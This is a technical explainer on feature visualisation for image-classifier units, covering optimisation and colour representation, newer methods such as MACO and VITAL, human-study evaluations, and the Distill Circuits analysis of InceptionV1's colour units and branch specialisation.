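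For most of its pictures, *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, the program applied these transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
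5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

### What the colours mean

The colour in a unit's picture depends partly on how the program represents colour, so it may not be the colour the unit prefers. In photographs, a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, because much of the variation is in brightness. The Fourier representation doesn't remove this correlation, so the 2017 method measures it in the training images and removes it separately.

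One method writes each pixel as x = Lz and optimises z instead of x. L is a triangular matrix that satisfies LLᵀ = Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the three colours, and is found by Cholesky decomposition. If the unit has colour weights w, the gradient with respect to z is Lᵀw. Converting that step back to pixel values multiplies it by L, so the pixel moves in the direction LLᵀw = Σw instead of w.

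Suppose that a unit weights red, green and blue by (1, −0.2, −0.2), and that each colour has variance 1 and correlation 0.9 with the others. Plain gradient ascent moves the pixel along (1, −0.2, −0.2), towards red. In the decorrelated space the three changes are:

- Red: 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.64
- Green: 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.52
- Blue: 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.52

If both methods start from mid-grey and raise red by 0.1, plain ascent gives (0.60, 0.48, 0.48), which is visibly reddish. The decorrelated method gives about (0.60, 0.58, 0.58), a slightly lighter grey with only a trace of red.

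This happens because the weights are the sum of a grey part, (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and a purely coloured part, (0.8, −0.4, −0.4). Multiplying by Σ enlarges the grey part 2.8 times and shrinks the coloured part to a tenth. The unit's weak sensitivity to brightness therefore affects the step far more than its much stronger sensitivity to red. The green filter has no grey part, so its step keeps the same hue and is a tenth as long.

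The ImageNet colour matrix in ryanholbrook's code implies realistic correlations of about 0.91 between red and green and between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue. With this matrix and plain gradient steps, a gradient of a given size changes brightness about 13 times as fast as the balance between red and blue, and more than 50 times as fast as the balance between green and purple. Adam narrows these gaps by adjusting its step sizes but doesn't remove them.

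The picture's final colour also depends on how the program keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Lucent, a PyTorch version of the 2017 software, passes them through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. With a sigmoid, both methods in the example approach pure red, (1, 0, 0), if they run to convergence. But with small gradient steps, the decorrelated method first turns the pixel a pinkish white, about (0.97, 0.92, 0.92), before green and blue start to fall. In a picture saved at that point, the unit would seem to respond to brightness. If the program instead clipped values to between 0 and 1 after each decorrelated step, red, green and blue would all rise to 1 and the pixel would stay white.

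Even when the optimisation converges, the image can misrepresent a unit's colour preference. A unit that computes a weighted sum of red, green and blue values responds most strongly when every colour with a positive weight is set to 1 and every colour with a negative weight is set to 0. For a unit with red, green and blue weights of (1, 0.05, −0.2), the result would be pure yellow, even though green contributes almost nothing to the response. Units in deeper layers are more complex and can favour intermediate colours, but a single image still can't show how sharply the response falls as the hue changes.

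Grey areas are also ambiguous because the program starts from faint noise around mid-grey. A grey area might activate the unit, or it might have stayed grey because it has no effect on the unit. It is sensible to make the picture both with and without colour decorrelation and to check how much the colours change with further steps. Any colour that differs between the versions needs a separate test, such as showing the unit flat colours.

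### Several images for one unit

One optimised picture shows only one way to activate a unit. *Feature Visualization* obtains several at once by adding a diversity term, which rewards a set of pictures for differing from one another. For each picture, the program first computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y

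It then compares the matrices of every pair of pictures, a and b, after writing each matrix as a long vector, vec(G):

C = −Σₐ Σ_b≠a [vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b)] / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

The program maximises C together with the unit's response. Suppose a layer has just two channels, one for red and one for green. If one picture activates only the red channel and another only the green, their Gram matrices share no nonzero entries and C is 0. If both pictures activate only the green channel, C is −2, because the sum counts the pair twice. Moving a pattern elsewhere in a picture barely affects C, because the Gram matrix sums over all positions.

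For one InceptionV1 unit, the simple picture resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. However, pushing the pictures to differ can itself add irrelevant details, including eyes.

Cadena and colleagues developed another diversity term, which maximises the smallest distance between any two pictures in the set. The average distance would work less well, because a set split between two opposite extremes can have a high average and still miss everything in between. They made the pictures as different as possible while keeping the average response above 90% of the unit's maximum. In one layer of VGG-19, this at least doubled the smallest distance, and for some units increased it up to a hundredfold.

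One of these units responded to a dark grid on a brighter background of any colour. The background in a single optimised image has to have some colour, and a viewer could easily mistake that colour for part of what the unit responds to. Looking at a diverse set of optimised images is therefore a useful check on whether a unit needs a particular colour.

### Generated images and photographs

Generated images are useful mainly because they can separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. If a unit responds to green regardless of texture, photographs that activate it may all contain blades of grass, but optimisation won't favour adding them to a generated image. If blades increase the response even slightly, however, they may appear in the image, so their presence doesn't prove that they are necessary.

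Optimisation is also more flexible. A researcher can maximise the responses of two units together to see how they interact, or follow one unit during training without depending on which photographs the collection includes.

Photographs show the range of a unit's responses better than generated images do, because a researcher can look at photographs that produce 100%, 70% or 20% of the maximum, while optimisation normally shows only the extreme. Photographs are also easier to interpret. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that people correctly predicted which of two photographs would activate an InceptionV1 unit more strongly 92% of the time after seeing natural examples, compared with 82% after seeing generated ones.

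### Newer methods

The 2017 method works on VGG and InceptionV1 but does poorly on later, deeper networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches. The generated images had much more energy in fine detail than natural photographs do. Fel and colleagues suspect that boosting the broad waves is no longer enough when a network is very deep.

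Their alternative, MACO, uses the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude at its average in ImageNet photographs, r, and optimises only the phases, φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into an image. Since the magnitudes can't change, fine detail can't build up beyond its usual level. The method needs only two transformations (random crops and added noise), and Fel and colleagues ran it for 256 steps.

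Fel and colleagues generated pictures for the classes of a ResNet and tested them on other classifiers. VGG16 assigned the intended class to 90% of MACO's pictures and 20% of those from the 2017 method. This test covers only final class scores, not intermediate units. MACO's crops and noise also weaken the response. Removing them for another network made the pictures look less natural but raised the average class score from about 5 to 11.7. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature.

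MACO's constraint also limits how it can show colour. It requires every wave to have its usual strength, but a flat field of one colour has no waves except its constant average. MACO therefore can't produce the plain yellow image that activated one VGG-19 unit in Engilberge and colleagues' experiment, and would have to show yellow within some pattern.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match the network's responses to the generated image with its responses to real image patches, instead of maximising the unit's response. For an intermediate unit, they collect the patches that activate it most strongly and record how the channels in earlier layers respond to them. They sort these responses and those to the generated image by size, then adjust the image to reduce the differences between the two sorted lists. Repeated patterns become less likely because they would produce too many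 high values.

Matching real patches could bring back the original problem with photographs. If a unit detects beaks and most of the birds stand on grass, the generated picture could include grass too. VITAL therefore weights each earlier response by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's activity. In a study with 58 participants, people rated VITAL's pictures of intermediate units as closer to the real patches than MACO's. This comparison favours VITAL because it uses such patches as its target. Generating a picture for an intermediate unit takes two to three minutes.

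There is still no accepted metric of human interpretability for comparing these methods. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which extends feature visualisation to image-generating diffusion models, therefore relies on visual inspection.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose replacing the single best image with a whole distribution of images. They look for the distribution that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a chosen average response. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The solution is

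q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of a natural image, s(x) is the response to it, and β controls the strength of the preference for high responses. If 90% of images give a response of 0 and 10% give a response of 2, setting β to 1 multiplies the weight of the second group by e², or about 7.4. Its share rises from 10% to 45%. At β = 2 the share is 86%.

Zhou and colleagues draw images from this distribution with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and they nudge each step towards a higher response. They tested the method on 100 features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained on a layer of the vision model DINOv3. Four human raters gave sets of its pictures a mean clarity score of 2.92 out of 4, compared with 1.92 for MACO, when the average response was roughly matched. The method is slower and uses more memory than direct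 optimisation, and because it relies on natural images, it may hide evidence that the network uses but that looks unnatural.

This reliance makes it especially hard to separate colour from texture. Among images that produce the same response, the formula leaves relative frequencies unchanged. In the earlier collection of 100 patches, green grass was nine times as common as either dry yellow grass or green paint. At high β, a unit that responds equally to anything green would therefore yield 90% green grass and 10% green paint, while one that responds equally to any blades would yield 90% green grass and 10% yellow grass. For either unit, a set of four pictures would all show green grass about two thirds of the time. Optimising an image without a learned prior gives less realistic results but could distinguish the two units, since it can produce green without blades.

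## Checking whether the generated image can be trusted

A generated image of plain green, with no blades of grass, looks like good evidence that a unit responds to green. *Feature Visualization* defends this reading by arguing that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

But this argument only concerns the unit's response to the generated image. Researchers usually want to know what drives its response to photographs, which could be something else. Even if the same thing drives both responses, a person who studies the generated image may be unable to predict how the unit will respond to other pictures. Experiments since 2020 have tested both points.

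### Comparing activity layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show any image, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs barely changes. Such tampering is probably rare, so they also checked an ordinary InceptionV1.

They reasoned that an image generated for the class "cat" should activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They used the units of the last layer because each of these stands for one known class. The check works as follows:

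1. Choose ten classes at random, generate ten images for each, and collect photographs of those classes that the network classifies correctly.
2. Record the activity that each image produces in every layer.
3. Compare pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when the same parts of a layer are relatively active for both.
4. Rescale the average correlation so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

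If s is the average correlation between generated images and photographs of the same class, the rescaled score is

(s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Suppose that in one layer, cat photographs correlate at 0.40 with one another and at 0.30 with photographs of other things. If generated cat images correlate at 0.31 with cat photographs, the score is (0.31 − 0.30)/(0.40 − 0.30) = 0.1.

In roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the real scores were close to 0, meaning that generated images of a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as photographs of unrelated classes did. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how the network processes natural images.

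That conclusion is too broad for colour units. The layers from conv2d0 to mixed3b are all in the part of the network with low scores, but the check used images generated for whole classes, not for units in those layers. An image generated for a unit in mixed3a passes through only a few layers before it reaches the unit, so the activity it produces has less chance to diverge from the activity produced by photographs.

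A low score can also mean that the method is working. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a generated image may have unusual low-level features, but they expect a good one to match photographs in the layers that respond to object parts. This is reasonable for a unit that responds to cats, but much less so for one that responds to green. If the generated image for the green unit leaves out the grass, it won't activate the units that respond to blades of grass, so it will score badly against photographs of lawns.

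The check can also miss the mistake that feature visualisation is supposed to prevent. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic generated image of a cow on grass would pass the check, even though the cow is irrelevant to the unit. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass automatically for the same reason.

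Geirhos and colleagues tested whether generated images fail simply because they look so unlike the training photographs. They measured similarities within two other collections of photographs, one of which contains none of ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same class still resembled one another far more than generated images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. However, this test compares unusual photographs with each other. A closer test would compare, for example, paintings of cats with photographs of cats.

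### What the strongest response can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation can guarantee anything about a unit. They treat the unit as a function f that turns an image into a response between 0 and 1, and they assume that optimisation works perfectly. The researcher therefore has the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with the response values f_max and f_min, and must predict f(x) for a new image x.

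Always guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. Their main theorem is that no other way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error. For any prediction method and any unit, there is a unit with the same two images and responses for which the prediction is off by at least (f_max − f_min)/2 on some image. This remains true if the researcher knows that f is a trained neural network, or that it only rises or only falls as its inputs increase. A second theorem shows that the researcher can't be sure whether a new response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

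Two made-up units that receive only red and green values, each between 0 and 1, illustrate the problem:

- Unit A: 0.01 + 0.99 × red − 0.01 × green
- Unit B: 0.99 + 0.01 × red − 0.99 × green

Both units give their highest response, 1, to pure red and their lowest, 0, to pure green. If optimisation runs to the end, it produces the same pair of pictures for both, and a researcher might reasonably call both units "red–green opponent". But a yellow patch, which has full red and full green, would distinguish them, because it produces a response of 0.99 in unit A and 0.01 in unit B. Unit A depends almost entirely on how much red there is, and unit B on how little green there is.

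The guarantee exists only for constants and straight lines in a single input. A known limit on how fast the response can change also helps determine whether a new response is nearer the maximum or the minimum, but only if the limit is strict enough.

These worst-case results show that misleading units are possible, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training often produces them. The theorems also give no reason to prefer photographs to generated images, because the same argument extends to a handful of the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. We can infer little about a unit's intermediate responses from extremes of any kind, so the remedy is to measure some intermediate responses directly.

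According to the theory, units closer to simple linear functions should be easier to understand from their visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues found preliminary support for this in 84 InceptionV1 units. They started from photographs that strongly activated each unit and optimised them further. People found the units easier to predict when the gradient changed direction less in the first few steps (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's scores). But a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was essentially unrelated to the scores.

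### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

A generated image could still be useful if it helps people predict a unit's responses well. The figures of 92% for natural examples and 82% for generated ones come from an experiment by Borowski and colleagues with ten participants. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's responses, would activate it more.

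The generated images helped, since participants without reference images scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. But natural examples made people more accurate, more confident and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the accuracy gap was wider, at 91% with natural examples and 72% with generated images. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't.

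People can succeed at this task without correctly identifying what the unit detects. If a unit responds to green and the reference photographs all show lawns, someone who thinks it detects grass will still pick the lawn. Natural examples can therefore score well because they include things that merely accompany the trigger. Borowski and colleagues fairly reply that these methods are meant to explain responses to natural images, but we can't tell from their results how often people identified the cause.

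In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested causal understanding more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated an InceptionV1 unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different part. One square reduced the response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. If generated images isolate what causes a unit to respond, they should be especially useful in this task.

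The study involved 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of five main conditions. Participants who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Those who saw generated images scored 67%, and those who saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch scored 66–67%. Always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied region would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

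The results are hard to apply to colour units, however, because each square had the average colour of the pixels it covered. A green square over a lawn hides the blades of grass but keeps most of the green, so the activation of a unit that responds to green might barely change. A person who had correctly identified the trigger as green would then have little basis for an answer. Grey squares would have been a better test for such units.

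Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with two whole photographs on nine networks. They tested 84 randomly chosen units in each network, and more than 1,900 people took part. With natural examples, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. Accuracy was lower with generated images in every network where the researchers tested them, including one trained to resist adversarial examples, although that training made the generated images more helpful. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1.

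The most worrying result came when the researchers made the task slightly harder. For two of the networks, they replaced the photographs that produced the most extreme responses with slightly less extreme ones, around the 99th percentile on the strong side. Accuracy with natural examples dropped sharply, and accuracy with generated images fell almost to chance. Most photographs that a network processes produce even less extreme responses, so someone who can recognise the photographs that activate a unit most strongly may know little about how it usually responds.

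| Study | What people predicted | No references | Generated images | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | Which photograph activates the unit more | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 people | The same | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | Which covered copy keeps more of the response | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Which photograph activates the unit more, in nine networks | not tested | lower than natural in every network tested | about 80% |

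### A control with uninformative images

Participants in the 2023 study saw both weakly and strongly activating images, so they could answer by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn, and one of the two new photographs does too, the other photograph is probably the right answer, whatever the unit detects.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs carry little or no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%, which is chance. Instead, 62 participants scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 46 participants scored 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, a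 vision transformer. Both scores were significantly above chance.

The two baselines differ enough to reverse the ranking of the networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, which made ResNet-50 look slightly easier to understand. Subtracting the new baselines leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32.

Whether the ranking reverses depends on the correction used. Someone who starts from 60% can gain at most 40 points, while someone who starts from 53.6% can gain 46.4. As a share of the available improvement, ResNet-50 scores 23/40 (57.5%) and ViT-B/32 scores 26.4/46.4 (56.9%), so the two networks are practically tied. The original three-point difference probably meant very little.

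Elimination is unlikely to explain why people did better with natural examples than with generated ones. Borowski and colleagues also tested people who saw only strongly activating images, and accuracy was still higher with natural examples. With a single reference image, for instance, it was 73% for natural examples and about 65% for generated ones.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In both, participants first see a generated image, nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, and heatmaps showing where the feature is active in each photograph. The features come from sparse autoencoders rather than single units.

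The first task tests whether people know where a feature is active. They click on a new photograph at the place where they expect the feature, and a heatmap of that photograph determines the score. Let p be the share of pixels with values no higher than the one at the click, and let p_μ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

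A click on a pixel of average value therefore scores 0.5, no matter how widely the activity spreads. If p_μ is 0.7, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and one at the 35th scores 0.25.

The second task tests whether people know what the feature represents. They write a short description and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Software then measures how well the description matches crops of the photographs that strongly activate the feature, and how closely different people's descriptions agree.

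Colin and colleagues applied these tasks to six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two had been trained on labelled photographs, and four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections for general use. The larger label-trained model had a median score of 86 out of 100 on the clicking task, while the foundation models scored between 71 and about 80. More capable models were not consistently easier or harder to understand.

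People's confidence did not reliably show how well they understood a model's features. DINOv2, one of the foundation models, received the highest average confidence, 3.68 out of 5, but came last on the clicking task and on agreement between descriptions, and second to last on how well the descriptions matched the photographs. Six models are too few to establish a general relationship between confidence and accuracy, but Zimmermann and colleagues found something similar in 2023. With natural examples, people's more confident answers were usually more accurate, whereas with generated images this was true for at most two networks.

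Participants can't solve the new tasks by elimination, but the tasks still don't show whether a feature responds to green or to grass. Clicking on the lawn scores well in either case, and both "green" and "grass" match crops of a lawn. Participants also saw generated images, photographs and heatmaps together, so the scores don't show how much the generated images contributed.

### Generated images as labels and hypotheses

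Defenders of feature visualisation can accept most of these results, because they treat a generated image as a convenient label for a unit, or as a hypothesis that other methods must check. Geirhos and colleagues note that a 2018 article by Olah and others uses the images as labels, pairing each unit with its visualisation in a "semantic dictionary". *Feature Visualization* warns that the method will never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own.

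In the article's example of such checking, photographs that activate the apparent dog-head unit mostly supported the interpretation that it responds to fur. One showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur, which would be unexpected if the unit needed a dog's head.

This is a good defence of the practice, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend nearly the same thing: using feature visualisation to explore, not to confirm, and always combining it with other methods. However, it gives up much of the original claim, because an image that reliably separated causes from correlates would already be evidence about the cause and would need less checking. Later readers who see a picture of green beside a unit may also treat the label "green" as an established result.

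For colour units, the hypothesis is at least cheap to test, because an experimenter can change the colours in a photograph and leave its shapes alone. A reasonable check has four steps:

1. Vary the seed, which sets the initial noise, and generate several images. If the colour changes from one run to the next, the unit probably doesn't need that particular colour. A colour that stays the same could still come from the program's colour settings.
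2. Generate a set of images with the diversity term. If green remains while the patterns change, green is a plausible trigger. If the patterns remain while the colours change, the unit probably responds to the pattern. Treat details that appear in only one image with suspicion, because the diversity term can introduce them.
3. Inspect weak as well as strong dataset examples. Sample photographs from the top of the unit's range, the 95th percentile, the 85th percentile and the median. Look for green photographs that leave the unit inactive, too, since a list of strong examples can never include them.
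4. Recolour the images. Change the hue of photographs that activate the unit while keeping their luminance fixed, and turn objects green in photographs that don't activate it. Write down the expected results first.

The table gives the expected results for three hypotheses about a unit whose strongest photographs all show green lawns.

| Image | Unit responds to green | Unit responds to blades | Unit needs both |
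|---|---|---|---|
| Original lawn | strong | strong | strong |
| Lawn recoloured purple | weak | strong | weak |
| Plain wall | weak | weak | weak |
| Plain wall recoloured green | strong | weak | weak |

Recoloured photographs are also artificial, so it helps to repeat the test with unedited photographs of dry grass and green paint. It also helps to check where the unit responds, because a unit that is active only along the border of the recoloured wall may be detecting the boundary between two colours rather than green.

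## What the Distill studies found inside InceptionV1

Recolouring tests can establish what one unit responds to, but running them on every unit of a network would be slow. Researchers based mainly at OpenAI did much of the preliminary sorting of InceptionV1's units. In Circuits, a series of articles published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021, they tried to explain the network through its individual units and the weights between them.

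In one study, the Distill researchers surveyed all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1. For each unit, they looked at generated images, photographs that activate it, its weights from the layer below and its use in the layer above. They then sorted the units by hand into families. They found colour units in all five layers, although the patterns these units respond to change with depth.

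### Colour from conv2d0 to mixed3b

Most units in conv2d0, InceptionV1's first layer, are Gabor filters or colour contrast units. Gabor filters respond to light and dark stripes or edges at a particular angle. Colour contrast units respond where one hue meets a roughly opposite hue, such as blue beside yellow. The Distill researchers found both kinds in the first layer of every vision model they examined, but InceptionV1's filters are messier than most. They suspect that training adjusted its early layers poorly because the network predates techniques such as batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity during training. A later version of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation has cleaner filters.

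The filters of conv2d1 cover a single position, so they can only recombine the conv2d0 channels at that position. This still lets some units respond to a wider range of patterns. A Gabor filter in conv2d0 may respond to an edge with light on the left but not on the right, and the layer usually has a second filter with the opposite weights. A conv2d1 unit with positive weights for both filters responds to either edge. Some colour contrast units in conv2d1 also tolerate more variation than those in conv2d0.

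Colour centre-surround units appear in conv2d2. They respond to a spot of one hue surrounded by the opposite hue, and similar units appear as late as the seventh or eighth layer.

In mixed3a, the group found "black and white" detectors, which respond to the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights into such a unit are negative and come from colour units in the layer below. The unit therefore computes roughly

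NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR colour 3 …)

A unit with only negative weights needs a positive bias to respond to anything. Suppose a black-and-white unit has a bias of 1 and a weight of −2 for each of three colour units. On a grey patch the colour units are all at 0, so the response is 1. If one of them rises to 0.5, the sum of the bias and weighted inputs falls to 0, and so does the response. More colour makes the sum negative, but rectification still returns 0, so any one colour has the same effect as several.

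The group suggests, but didn't test, that these units could help to recognise black-and-white photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet classes than in others. Contrast units also change at this depth. Before mixed3a they compare two nearly opposite hues, while from mixed3a onwards many compare a colour with grey.

The next layer, mixed3b, still has colour centre-surround units, and also has units that respond to object boundaries. The boundary units combine several cues, including changes of colour and texture, and respond in much the same way whichever colour is on which side.

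### Families in different hues

Many colour units are variants of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe families whose members respond to the same pattern in different orientations, sizes or hues. One centre-surround unit might respond to a green spot on purple, for example, and others to the same arrangement with both hues shifted. The name for this property, equivariance, comes from group theory:

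f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is an image, f(x) is the list of the family's responses, and g is a transformation such as a rotation, which changes the image on the left side of the equation and reorders the responses on the right. A family of ten evenly spaced curve units satisfies the equation if rotating the image by 36 degrees moves each unit's response to its neighbour. A hue family would satisfy it if shifting every colour around the hue circle did the same. Real families satisfy the equation only approximately, and some have missing members.

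Colour contrast units vary in both hue and orientation, and the two are linked:

(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°)

The small green filter shows why. After the sign change, its weights for red, green and blue are (−0.5, 1, −0.5) in the left column and (0.5, −1, 0.5) in the right, so it responds to green on the left and purple on the right. Rotating the hue by 180 degrees swaps green and purple, which flips the sign of every weight. Rotating the filter by 180 degrees swaps the two columns. Both rotations produce a filter that responds to purple on the left and green on the right.

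The rule therefore follows from the shape of the pattern, so the network doesn't have to learn it separately. The rule also affects how many different units a family can have. Six hues and four orientations give 24 descriptions but only 12 distinct contrast units.

The rule doesn't apply to centre-surround units, because rotating a spot by 180 degrees leaves it unchanged, while shifting the hues by 180 degrees swaps the colours of the spot and its surroundings. Nor does it apply to units that compare a colour with grey. Rotating a red-and-grey boundary by 180 degrees puts the red on the other side, while shifting its hue by 180 degrees turns the red to cyan and leaves the grey unchanged.

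### How the colour units connect

The weights between these families are also regular, so researchers can trace how one kind of colour unit is built from another. In one circuit, green–purple contrast units combine to form centre-surround units.

At the left edge of a green spot on purple, purple is on the left and green is on the right. At the right edge, the order is reversed. A contrast unit for purple on the left and green on the right should therefore excite the centre-surround unit from positions to the left of its centre and inhibit it from positions to the right. For contrast units at other orientations, the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation. The resulting unit responds to the spot however the picture is rotated. A unit for a purple spot on green needs the same weights with their signs reversed.

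Another circuit begins with two weighted combinations of units, one for colour in general and one for black and white. Together they produce units that respond to grey on one side and colour on the other, at various orientations. Later units combine these to respond to a grey spot surrounded by colour, or a coloured spot surrounded by grey.

Olah and colleagues also traced the weights between centre-surround units of different hues in successive layers. The earlier unit with the same hue excites the later unit, those with slightly different hues inhibit it, and the weights from those with very different hues are close to zero. This sharpens the later unit's preference for its hue.

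Suppose each earlier unit has a response of 1 to its own hue, 0.6 to a hue 30 degrees away and 0.2 to one 60 degrees away. A later unit for green has a weight of 1 for the earlier green unit and −0.5 for each earlier unit whose hue is 30 degrees from green.

- Green gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.
- A hue 30 degrees from green gives 0.6 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.

The earlier green unit keeps 60% of its response to the neighbouring hue, but the later one loses all of it. The real example is tidier than most because the researchers picked units with simple connections. Some other units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights.

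Colour contrast also helps the network detect shape. Colour-contrast units excite a horizontal-line unit if their colours change across the line, whatever the hues, and inhibit it if their colours change along the line. The horizontal-line unit therefore responds more strongly to a line with different colours on its two sides than to the same line on a uniform background. This suggests that colour is useful for more than identifying hues, since a change of hue often marks the edge of an object.

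### Colour units in a separate branch

Some colour units are also grouped together within a layer. The branches of a mixed layer run separately until the layer joins their outputs. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, report that all nine of mixed3a's units that distinguish black and white from colour are in the branch with 5 × 5 filters, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units.

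If the nine units were scattered at random, the first would have a 32 in 256 chance of landing in that branch. The second would then have a 31 in 255 chance, and so on. The probability that all nine would land there is

(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

or about 2.5 in a billion. The researchers noticed the pattern after the fact, so they might have picked out another one if chance had supplied it. But even with a thousand equally unlikely patterns to notice, the probability of finding one would be only about 2.5 in a million. The calculation does assume that nobody used a unit's branch to decide which family it belonged to.

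In mixed3b, the 5 × 5 branch holds 96 of the 480 units, including all 30 that respond to curves and shapes made from curves. Filter size could partly explain this, because the 5 × 5 branches have the largest filters as well as the fewest units. However, Voss and colleagues point out that mixed3a and mixed3b contain fairly similar features at the same scale. If filter size alone determined which features a branch developed, mixed3a's 5 × 5 branch should contain curve units and mixed3b's should contain colour units, but they found neither.

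An older example comes from AlexNet, whose designers split the first two layers into separate halves to train it on two graphics processors. One half developed black-and-white Gabor filters, and the other units for broad patches of colour. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, when they split the early layers of other networks in two, and when they train on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. This repetition is better evidence of a general tendency than the nine units in mixed3a, which come from a single trained network.

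Voss and colleagues think a feedback loop causes the specialisation. Early units in a branch are useful only if later units in the same branch can build on them, and later units develop features that suit what the early ones provide. A slight initial bias towards colour could therefore grow during training.

The researchers also looked for the division in networks without separate branches in their first two layers. They took the absolute sizes of the weights between these layers and applied singular value decomposition, a method that extracts the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, so units of each kind mostly connect to different units in the next layer. The second pattern seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. When they trained a small network with four early branches, two became mostly black and white and two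 mostly colour, with different levels of detail.

Later studies found that the branches are less separate than counting units suggests. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers, so that each feature could draw on several units. Gorton first trained them on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one. But in an autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b, even the most concentrated features drew only about 80% of their positive weight from the 5 × 5 branch, and many features seemed to be spread across branches. Curve features were still unusually common among the concentrated ones.

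*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this work to layers mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4d, colour features generally drew a large share of their weight from the branch with 1 × 1 filters, while animal-part features drew about 40–60% of theirs from the 5 × 5 branch. The study gives examples but doesn't classify every feature, so its results can't be used for a probability calculation like the one for mixed3a.

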